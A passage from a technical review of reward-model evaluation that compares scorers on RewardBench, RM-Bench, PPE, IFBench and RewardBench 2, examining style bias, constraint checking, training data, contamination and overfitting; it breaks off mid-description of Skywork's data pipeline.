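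### Larger models were not reliably better

Two families of chat models let Lambert and colleagues compare sizes while the training recipe stayed roughly the same. Both families used DPO.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 7B | 97.5% | 56.1% | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 95.8% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Tulu 2, 70B | 97.5% | 60.5% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
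| Qwen 1.5, 0.5B | 35.5% | 62.9% | 75.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | 53.6% | 69.1% | 81.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 1.5, 14B | 57.3% | 70.2% | 83.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 72B | 62.3% | 66.0% | 81.3% | 45.7% |

Tulu 2 70B got 20 more of the 456 pairs right than the 7B model, a gain of 4.4 points. When only the percentages are available, a difference must be about 6 points to be significant, so size may have had no effect. The two models got the same number of Neighbor pairs right. Qwen 1.5 peaked at 14B and then fell by 4.2 points, which is also below the threshold. Most of that drop came from GPTInst.

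The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, beat Tulu 2 70B on Chat Hard but scored well below chance on Chat. On the pairs that set GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, it preferred Alpaca's answer 91 times out of 100. A preference for short answers would explain this, because Alpaca 7B usually writes far less than GPT-4 Turbo. On another Chat subset, where the right and wrong responses have nearly the same average length, it scored 65.3%.

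Such a preference helps on adversarial pairs, where the wrong response is often longer and more polished. It can push accuracy above 50% without any better grasp of the instruction, just as a bias towards polish can push accuracy below 50%. A high Chat Hard score is therefore convincing only alongside a high score on ordinary pairs, which ArmoRM has and the small Qwen models lack.

### DPO models compared with scalar reward models

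After ArmoRM, the best open scorers on Chat Hard were DPO models, led by Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (70.2%), Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (69.1%) and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (68.6%). But all three had unusually low Chat scores. Among models above 90% on Chat, scalar reward models and DPO models scored about the same on Chat Hard. The scalar models Eurus-RM-7b and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 65.6% and 65.1%, and the DPO models Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7b-beta scored 64.0% and 62.7%.

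Two DPO models scored much lower on GPTInst than on Neighbor. Zephyr-7b-beta scored 27.2% on GPTInst and 70.9% on Neighbor, and StableLM-2-12b-chat scored 18.5% and 73.1%. Each of the two scalar models had scores within 6 points of each other on these subsets. ChatGPT wrote the wrong responses in GPTInst, which may explain the DPO models' low scores there. Responses in ChatGPT's style are often the preferred ones in preference data for chat models, so DPO may have made that style more probable whether or not the response answered the question. Lambert and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

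RewardBench tested how much the reference model matters by rescoring 14 DPO models with only the trained model's probabilities. All 14 did worse on Chat Hard, by 10 to 31 points. Without the reference model, a response can win just because language models in general assign it a high probability.

For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, dropping the reference model from the scoring formula lowered Chat Hard from 70.2% to 41.1% but raised Chat from 57.3% to 88.0%, even though the trained model was the same. If the new formula had only made the scorer worse at detecting violations, both scores should have fallen. The rise in Chat suggests that the formula changed which surface features the scorer favoured, and that part of the original 70.2% came from a bias that happened to suit the test.

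DPO models also did poorly on older test sets of human preferences, where Tulu 2 70B averaged 52.8% and ArmoRM averaged 74.3%. Some scalar models had trained on data from the same sources as these test sets, but Starling-RM-34B had not, and it still scored 71.4%. In 2024, a developer who wanted a general-purpose scorer would have had little reason to choose a DPO model over a good scalar one.

### Top scores passed 90% within months

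In mid-2024, ArmoRM's 76.8% was the best Chat Hard score for an open model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro led the judges with 80.6%. By October, the leaderboard scores listed in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) included 81.8% for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B and 87.1% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, though the leaderboard's maintainers had not verified Nemotron's score. The paper's own model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 91.4%.

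A model can reach an overall score that high only if it also does well on the adversarial pairs. A score of 91.4% means 417 correct pairs. Even if the model got all 137 natural and MT-Bench pairs right, it must have got at least 280 of the 319 adversarial pairs right, or 88%. GPT-4 scored 71% with the plain prompt in 2023.

Later models scored higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average of 97.8% over RewardBench's four main sections for its best 8B model. The model must therefore have scored at least about 91% on Chat Hard, even if it had perfect scores on the other three. That leaves little room for improvement, since the two experts who checked a sample of LLMBar pairs agreed on only 75 of 80 (94%). Malik and colleagues replaced Chat Hard with a new subset called Focus in RewardBench 2.

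### Training data explains most of the rise

Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on three collections of preference pairs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. These are the Chat Hard scores:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, an earlier mixture | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Preference 378K, new sources, unfiltered | 84.5% | 87.5% |
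| Skywork 80K, the new sources after filtering | 87.3% | 91.4% |

Switching to the new sources added about 16 or 17 points, although it nearly halved the number of pairs. Filtering added another 3 or 4 points, though for either model alone that gain could be noise. The larger base model scored 3 to 4 points higher on each collection. Chat scores were slightly lower with the new data, so the gain was limited to the harder pairs, reasoning and safety.

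Most of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM had scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the pair. Liu and colleagues kept the top-scoring 30% of the maths and coding pairs and 10% of the rest, somewhat favouring data from stronger models.

ArmoRM therefore supplied the labels for 73% of the final collection, yet the models trained on that collection beat ArmoRM by more than 10 points on Chat Hard. Choosing between the best and worst of five responses is easier than judging a close pair, so the labels may be more accurate than ArmoRM's Chat Hard score suggests. But other data in the mixture probably trained the models not to favor polished wrong answers.

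The most likely source of the gain is OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs designed to correct biases such as a preference for length. Strong models wrote its rejected responses, which look well-formed but contain specific errors. LLMBar's GPTOut pairs were made in a similar way. An earlier model released with OffsetBias had reached 81.8% with only 8 billion parameters. OffsetBias makes up a tenth of the filtered collection, but Liu and colleagues did not train a version without it, so its share of the gain is unknown.

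Training on pairs like those in the test is legitimate, since a developer who wants a reward model to put the instruction ahead of polish should train it on examples where the two conflict. But it changes what the score means. LLMBar measured how well the 2023 scorers' ordinary preference training carried over to an unfamiliar kind of conflict. The Skywork models had already trained on similar pairs, so their scores don't measure the same thing.

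### Overlap between training prompts and test prompts

In late 2024 the RewardBench team found that the Skywork data shared prompts with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert listed the matches, which had to share at least seven consecutive words, in a GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them when it generated Magpie data.

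Of the 673 RewardBench prompts with a match, 530 were maths or coding problems. Only 41 were from Chat Hard, or 9% of that section. Even if the overlap had switched all 41 pairs from wrong to right, it would have raised the Chat Hard score by at most 9 points. The matches are also only between prompts, and a prompt alone does not show which response the benchmark labels as correct.

Liu and colleagues removed almost 5,000 training pairs whose prompts matched benchmark prompts and retrained both models. On Chat Hard, the 27B model fell from 91.4% to 89.9% (7 pairs), and the 8B model rose from 87.3% to 88.4% (5 pairs). Both changes are well within the margin of error. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) calls the cleaned 8B model's benchmark score decontaminated, which is slightly too strong because 445 training prompts still matched. Removing those as well made almost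 no difference.

Prompt overlap does not explain the rise to 90%. The older Preference 700K mixture contained 15,349 matching prompts, nearly three times as many as the original Skywork collection, but models trained on it scored much lower on Chat Hard.

### Signs of overfitting

Developers can also overfit without copying any test data, by keeping whichever choices raise the benchmark score. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench and picked the one with the best overall average. Chat Hard scores ranged from 87.3% to 91.8% across the eight. After releasing their models, they filtered the data again and raised the 27B model's overall average from 93.8% to 96.8%. They held back the improved versions for further testing and wrote that it was unclear whether such scores came from overfitting or from a better reward signal for RLHF.

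Results on RM-Bench, which uses different traps, suggest that the improvement was narrow. RM-Bench varies the style of right and wrong responses separately, and in its Hard setting the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the cleaned 27B Skywork model scored 42.1% in this setting, which is below chance. A Gemma 2 9B model trained on the same data scored 42.4%, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one training run. Many RM-Bench errors are subtle mistakes of fact or reasoning, which may be harder to detect than an answer to the wrong question. Still, a model that gets about 90% of Chat Hard right can prefer the more elaborate response when it misses the error.

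The V2 models also do much better on RM-Bench. The best one scores 93.5% in the Hard setting, which would be strong evidence of a general improvement if its training data had excluded the test data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) doubts that it did. He points out that nearly all seven benchmarks on which the model leads had published their prompts and responses by October 2024, and that searching for shared word sequences misses paraphrases.

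His test for overfitting used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. He deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The best V2 model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. The V2 model's drop is hard to attribute to chance, but with so few questions, the gap between its drop and the others' is less certain. The test also provides no direct evidence about Chat Hard.

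A similar experiment on Chat Hard would rewrite the prompts and responses while keeping the reason that one response is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of RewardBench with altered examples, but notes that any fixed set may eventually enter training data. Outsiders could not check the V2 models' training data directly, because Skywork had not released it and had no plans to when Zhilin Wang wrote in July 2025.

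## Late 2024 to early 2025: controlling for style and testing checkable constraints

A scorer can fail a Chat Hard comparison because it misses a violation or because it detects the violation and still prefers the more polished response. Three benchmarks from late 2024 and early 2025 help separate these failures, which the Chat Hard score does not distinguish. RM-Bench presents the same answers in different styles, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses constraints that a program can check, and IFBench varies how many constraints the wrong response breaks.

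### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct and incorrect responses to prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat, the researchers prompted it to insert a factual error into its own correct answer, and human annotators confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or unit tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. In the safety pairs, the wrong response either refuses a harmless request or helps with a harmful one.

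Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Three correct versions and three incorrect ones give nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

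In chat, the short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the detailed incorrect ones average 406 without formatting and 489 with it.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 36 models, all domains | 77.7% | 65.1% | 43.9% |
| Average of 36 models, chat only | 84.3% | 67.9% | 31.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, all domains | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chat only | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
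| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, all domains | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, all domains | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Giving the wrong answer the more elaborate style lowered average accuracy by 21 points, from 65.1% to 43.9%, and 26 of the 36 models fell below chance. In chat, accuracy dropped by 36 points. The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models under style interference, but that figure is the hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. That model averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons.

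The model's hard accuracy was below its 46.6% average in three of the four domains: 34% in chat, 28% in maths and 31% in code. The domains count equally, so it must have scored about 93% on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer in any style.

### Style often outweighs an error that the model detects

One example in the paper is a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong response, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, so the extra clause affected the score much more than the error did.

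The simple model used for LLMBar gives a rough estimate of how often style overrides an error that a reward model can detect. When both responses have the same style, surface quality should favour neither (s = 50%), so the share of errors detected is twice the accuracy minus 100%. For the Skywork model in chat, that is 60%. When style favours the right answer in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs, the share of errors that decide the verdict despite style is the sum of the two scores minus 100%, or only 29%. By this estimate, style overrode about half of the errors that the Skywork model could detect.

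AI judges had the same weakness. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested several on RM-Bench's chat pairs. GPT-4o's score fell from 71.4% when the styles matched to 27.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 60.5% to 15.0%.

Much of the bias seems to come from the preference data. The RM-Bench results include four scalar reward models of 13 billion parameters, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, scored 87.0% on easy pairs and 15.5% on hard ones. The one trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, scored 69.2% and 49.7%. On normal pairs, the two were only 7 points apart. Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with these four models had less style bias when their reward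 model had higher hard accuracy in chat, though four models are too few to establish how strong the link is.

Across RM-Bench, DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points higher than scalar models trained on the same four datasets. This comparison is fairer than RewardBench's, where the DPO and scalar models had different training data.

A scorer can also be biased towards plain responses. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which fits its high Chat Hard score and low Chat score on RewardBench. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a related problem in reward models that score several qualities separately and combine them. A penalty for wordiness helps on hard pairs, but it can produce the wrong verdict when the correct response is longer. As with Chat Hard, a high score on hard pairs is convincing only alongside high scores on the rest.

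Later models are less biased by this measure. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces a comparison in which all eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored above chance on hard pairs. The lowest score was 54.8%. However, the models' training data may overlap with the test.

RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. One reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that the benchmark does not measure.

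Length also matters in ordinary pairs that nobody has restyled. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared scorers' choices with 16,038 user votes from Chatbot Arena. Starling-RM-34B agreed with 62.9% of the votes overall, but with only 39.2% when users had chosen the shorter response. Agreement fell from 66.6% to 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B, but rose from 59.3% to 62.7% for Nemotron, one of the few models above chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

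### PPE: constraints that a program checks

The votes make up half of PPE. The other half uses questions with checkable answers, including prompts from IFEval, which tests whether language models follow constraints on features such as length, format and capitalisation. A program checks whether each response passes, so the labels don't depend on anyone's preferences.

Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. They discarded prompts that a model nearly always passed or nearly always failed, then drew 128 prompts per model, for 512 in total. From each prompt's responses they made five pairs, for 2,560 in total. Each pair had one passing and one failing response from the same model, so neither response came from a stronger model. They also began every prompt with a sentence stressing that all instructions must be followed exactly, so the scorer was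 given the criterion.

PPE measures pairwise accuracy and a best-of-K score, which is how often the scorer's top-ranked response out of K passes the program's check. K goes up to 32. The AI judges have only pairwise scores, because comparing 32 responses at once is impractical for them.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-K score |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64% | 65.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 63% | 62.3% |
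| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62% | 65.2% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 62% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 64.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 63.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 58% | 60.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 58% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (judge) | 56% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B (judge) | 56% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 58.3% |
| Length only | 52% | 53.9% |

These scores are only slightly above chance. The five pairs from each prompt are not independent, so the margin of error is between 1.9 points (if all 2,560 pairs are counted separately) and 4.2 points (if only the 512 prompts are). At the wider margin, the 27B Skywork model's score is indistinguishable from chance.

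The judges' accuracy varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer in 86% of PPE's pairs of maths solutions, but in 58% of the IFEval pairs and 54% of the coding pairs.

Always choosing the longer response gives 52%, so length barely predicts which response complies. If other surface features are equally uninformative, a scorer at 64% detected about 28% of the violations, and one at 56% detected about 12%. Scores on LLMBar's pairs with checkable constraints were mostly far below chance, presumably because a stronger writer had produced the wrong response in those pairs.

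Every prompt has some passing responses among its 32, so a perfect scorer choosing from all of them would get a best-of-K score of 100%. The best reward model picked a response that broke a constraint about a third of the time.

Progress on these pairs was slow at first. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model, when it made a single judgment. Its top score was 70.4%, when it combined 32 sampled judgments.

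### IFBench: one broken constraint among several

Two benchmarks share the name IFBench. The one from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tests the language models that write responses, using 58 types of checkable constraint. From here on, "IFBench" means the benchmark from Peng and colleagues, which tests scorers.

IFBench has 444 pairs of responses. To build them, the researchers took short instructions from OpenAssistant and had GPT-4o add three to five constraints to each, worded as part of the request. A program can check some of these, such as word counts and keywords, but not those about content or tone. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses per instruction. In each pair, the chosen response meets every constraint and the rejected one breaks at least one.

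The pairs fall into three groups according to how many constraints the rejected response breaks. The last column below pools all 444 pairs.

| Scorer | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133) | One broken (264) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
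| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2% | 59.4% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 74.4% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| ArmoRM with program checks | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 75.5% |

Most scorers could tell a response that ignored several constraints from one that met them all. When the worse response broke only one constraint, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored no differently from chance, within a margin of error of about 6 points. The two judges that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did somewhat better. Llama 3 8B scored 13% overall and 3% on JudgeBench, so it probably failed to give usable verdicts rather than preferring bad responses.

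The last row is RewardAgent, the system that Peng and colleagues built. GPT-4o mini reads the prompt, lists the checkable constraints and writes a short Python function to test each one. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. RewardAgent then takes the share of constraints that a response passes and adds it to the response's ArmoRM score. When a prompt calls for facts, the system also adds a score for factual accuracy.

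RewardAgent beat ArmoRM alone by almost 13 points, and nearly all of the gain came from pairs with one broken constraint. To test whether the programs written by GPT-4o mini were responsible, the researchers replaced them with a direct score from the same model. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, so GPT-4o mini was much more useful for writing tests than for judging responses directly.

The checks may also help in training. Peng and colleagues sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, used each scorer to choose the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The model scored 58.2% on IFEval when a version of RewardAgent built on small open models chose the pairs, and 52.7% when ArmoRM did. When the responses came from other models, the scores were 59.4% with RewardAgent and 58.6% with ArmoRM. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, according to *Cross-Relational Preference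 Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), so even the larger gap could be due to chance.

### What the scorer must detect, and who supplied the labels

| Test | What the scorer must detect | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | An error of fact, reasoning or safety, whatever the style | Human annotators for chat, known answers and unit tests for maths and code, the type of prompt for safety |
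| PPE, IFEval part | A broken checkable constraint | IFEval's program |
| IFBench | One or more broken constraints, including tone and content | An automated check built with GPT-4o |

RM-Bench has reliable labels, but its prompts state no special criterion. It tests whether a scorer lets style override correctness, so a scorer could pass and still ignore a word limit. PPE's labels are exact, but they cover only what a program can test. They don't reflect anything else about a response, so an excellent answer that is one word too short counts as wrong. Human voters may be more forgiving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 68.4% of Chatbot Arena votes on instruction-following prompts. Its agreement with IFEval's program was 10 points lower, although the prompts and responses were different.

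IFBench comes closest to the mixed requests that users make, but its labels are the least certain. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with only 54.4% of the labels on pairs with one broken constraint, even though it was used to build the set. This may be because checking constraints one at a time is much easier than comparing two whole responses. Some labels may also be wrong, particularly those for tone and content, and Peng and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

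Five scorers appear in both the IFEval part of PPE and the experiments of Peng and colleagues:

| Scorer | RM-Bench chat, same style | RM-Bench chat, wrong answer more elaborate | PPE, IFEval part | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 72.6% | 19.9% | 64% | 59.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 74.4% | 26.1% | 62% | 63.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.7% | 34.6% | 58% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7% | 35.1% | 54% | 63.1% |
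| GPT-4o mini (judge) | 60.5% | 15.0% | 56% | 56.1% |

The four reward models rank in exactly the opposite order on PPE and on RM-Bench's hard pairs. That could be a coincidence, since there are only four models and the gaps on PPE are small, but there is no sign that a model that resists the influence of style is also good at detecting broken constraints. The clearest case is the 27B Skywork model, which had scored 91.4% on Chat Hard but was close to guessing when the violation involved length or format.

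## 2025: RewardBench 2 and precise instructions

The 27B Skywork model's contrasting results on Chat Hard and PPE are hard to interpret because the two differ in format and prompts. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, allows a cleaner comparison because it measures both abilities in the same way. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. Precise Instruction Following (160 prompts) tests whether a scorer detects responses that break exact constraints, and Focus (495 prompts) tests whether it detects responses that don't address the question. The other four cover factual accuracy, maths, safety and questions with several equally good answers.

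### How the precise-instruction prompts work

Malik and colleagues took the 160 prompts from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. They added one constraint to each prompt from an existing list of checkable constraints. They made sure by hand that each constraint suited its prompt, since a rule about variable names makes sense only for a coding question.

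Five strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. A program checked whether each response met the added constraint, and the researchers chose one that passed and three that failed. In one example, a user asks for the root meaning of politics, and the constraint is to put an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the word to the Greek "politikos", so a scorer that judges only the explanations has almost no basis for choosing between them. The three wrong responses also contain emojis, but not after every sentence.

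All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. With different models, a poor response that obeys the constraint could compete with an excellent one that ignores it, and it would be unclear which is better. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, and using one model for all four responses should cancel this bias. LLMBar did not control its constraint pairs in this way.

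The researchers also dropped the constraints that most damaged the writing, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet. The remaining constraints may still affect the scores. An answer without the letter u probably reads a little less naturally than one that ignores the rule, so a scorer that rewards ordinary prose may be biased towards responses that break the rule.

### Scores from June 2025

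The first version of the paper lists 25 scorers. The table shows ten of them. Guessing would give 25% on both subsets.

| Scorer | Type | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | AI judge | 86.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | AI judge | 83.1% | 46.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 97.6% | 45.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 90.3% | 41.9% |
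| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 93.2% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | 73.4% | 39.7% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 72.9% | 33.1% |

Only two of the 25 scorers picked the compliant response more than half the time, and both were AI judges. QRM-Gemma-2-27B had the second-highest average over all six subsets, yet on more than 60% of the prompts it chose a response that broke the constraint.

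A scorer's Focus score poorly predicts how well it will do on precise instructions. Across all 25 scorers, the correlation is 0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Sampling error on 160 prompts would make any real correlation look weaker, but a strong one should still be visible.

Some judges, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did much worse on Focus than the reward models. Tied ratings may be one reason, but Malik and colleagues report the better of two prompting methods for each judge, so the format should not have lowered their scores much.

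### Why an off-topic answer is easier to detect than a broken constraint

Focus borrows its method from LLMBar. A language model rewrites a user's prompt into a slightly different request, and the responses to the rewritten prompts become the wrong answers to the original. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses instead discuss the effect on international relations, the environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion.

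These responses would probably have misled many of the scorers of 2023, but Focus is an easier test than LLMBar. Malik and colleagues did not select examples that a judge got wrong. The right and wrong responses also come from the same pool of eight language models, so polish should mislead a scorer less often than in LLMBar's Neighbor subset. A model that scores 95% on Focus would not necessarily score 95% on the LLMBar pairs, even after allowing for the different formats.

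Evidence that a response is off topic appears throughout its text. In the atomic bomb example, nearly every sentence of a wrong response is about the aftermath, so a scorer can miss several and still notice that the response is about something else. Language models are good at this kind of judgment because they learn to represent what a passage is about.

A response may violate a constraint in only one place. Suppose the prompt asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and nine of the response's ten sentences have one. The scorer must work out from the prompt what to look for, check every sentence and let the single failure outweigh everything else. Constraints on letters are harder still, because language models process text as tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words, rather than as individual letters. A scalar reward model also has to produce its score in one pass,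 without writing down a count or a list along the way.

Ordinary preference data provides little training signal for such checks, because people comparing two responses usually care about accuracy, clarity and tone, and few count sentences. The data does contain many pairs in which people preferred the response that answered the question to one that didn't.

### Training data that helped with Focus but not with constraints

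Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork 80K collection includes the OffsetBias pairs. The table compares the best model for each combination of starting model and data.

| Starting model | Focus, Tulu data | Focus, Skywork data | Precise instructions, Tulu data | Precise instructions, Skywork data |
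|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 35.6% | 37.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.3% | 89.3% | 33.1% | 39.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.5% | 86.3% | 35.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 45.0% | 38.1% |

Switching from Tulu to Skywork data raised the Focus score by 15 points on average and the precise instructions score by only 1. Focus rose for all five starting models, though the first three are closely related, so these are not five independent trials. On precise instructions, two of the five models did no better with the Skywork data, and all the changes are small enough to be noise.

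Training on both collections raised the Qwen model to 44.4% on precise instructions and left the other models' scores roughly unchanged. With the same training data, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9%, lower than the 44.4% for the 8B version.

This supports the view that the two subsets measure different abilities. It also explains how reward models could improve so much on Chat Hard without getting better at constraints. Most Chat Hard pairs test whether a reward model can tell which response answers the right question, and training on the Skywork data improves that skill.

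### What 40% means as a pairwise score

A 40% score on RewardBench 2 looks worse than the 54% to 64% that reward models scored on the IFEval part of PPE. To compare them, one has to assume something about how a scorer's numbers vary. A common choice is to treat the scores as independent draws from normal distributions with equal variance. Suppose that wrong responses have a mean score of 0, the correct one has a mean of δ, and every standard deviation is 1. Then:

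pairwise accuracy = Φ(δ/√2)

best-of-4 accuracy = ∫ φ(t − δ) Φ(t)³ dt

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from it falls below t. For every score t that the correct response might get, the second formula multiplies the density at t by the probability that all three wrong responses score below t.

A best-of-4 accuracy of 40% corresponds to δ = 0.52 and a pairwise accuracy of 64%. The highest score in the revised paper, 66.3%, corresponds to δ = 1.36 and a pairwise accuracy of 83%.

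The answer is different if a scorer recognises the compliant response on a share k of prompts and guesses on the rest. Its best-of-4 accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, and its pairwise accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Under this assumption, a best-of-4 score of 40% means that k is 20% and the pairwise accuracy is 60%.

| Best-of-4 accuracy | Pairwise, normal scores | Pairwise, recognise or guess |
|---|---|---|
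| 25% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| 37.2% (QRM-Gemma-2-27B) | 62% | 58% |
| 40% | 64% | 60% |
| 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash preview) | 76% | 70% |
| 66.3% (revised paper's highest) | 83% | 78% |
| 95.4% (QRM-Gemma-2-27B on Focus) | 98% | 97% |

Three of the reward models also have PPE scores: 58% for ArmoRM, 61% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 54% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Their RewardBench 2 scores convert to 65% or 66% under the normal assumption and 60% to 62% under the other. The second assumption fits the PPE scores slightly better, but there is too little evidence to choose between them. Under the normal assumption, the margin of error alone means a RewardBench 2 score of 40% could correspond to anything from 58% to 71%.

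Both benchmarks therefore give similar results for the reward models available before mid-2025. When quality is roughly equal, these models prefer a compliant response to a non-compliant one about three times in five. Scores on RewardBench 2 are lower mainly because the compliant response has to beat three others at once.

### An 8B reward model takes the lead

Malik and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and added newer scorers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first on precise instructions with 66.3% (106 of the 160 prompts), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61.9%. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B and PGRM, both designed to take written criteria, came next with 54.4% and 50.6%. The Skywork paper reports 67.8% for an experimental version of its 8B model, a difference of only two or three prompts.

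The leader is a scalar reward model with no separate input for criteria. It beats LMUnit, which has nine times as many parameters, by 11.9 points, just above the threshold of about 11 for a significant difference. Its lead over PGRM is clearer.

The gain over earlier scalar reward models is more surprising. The first-generation Skywork model built on the same Llama model scored 42.5%, and the Skywork team attributes the gain mainly to better training data.

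### How Skywork made the training data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes 40 million preference pairs that the team collected from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team trained its main models on 26 million pairs that passed checking.

In the first stage, a language model described the qualities a user would want for each pair and wrote a short guideline for choosing between the two responses. Human annotators checked and edited these notes, then used them to pick the better response. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did this work, typically labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, and the whole effort took about nine months.

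The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

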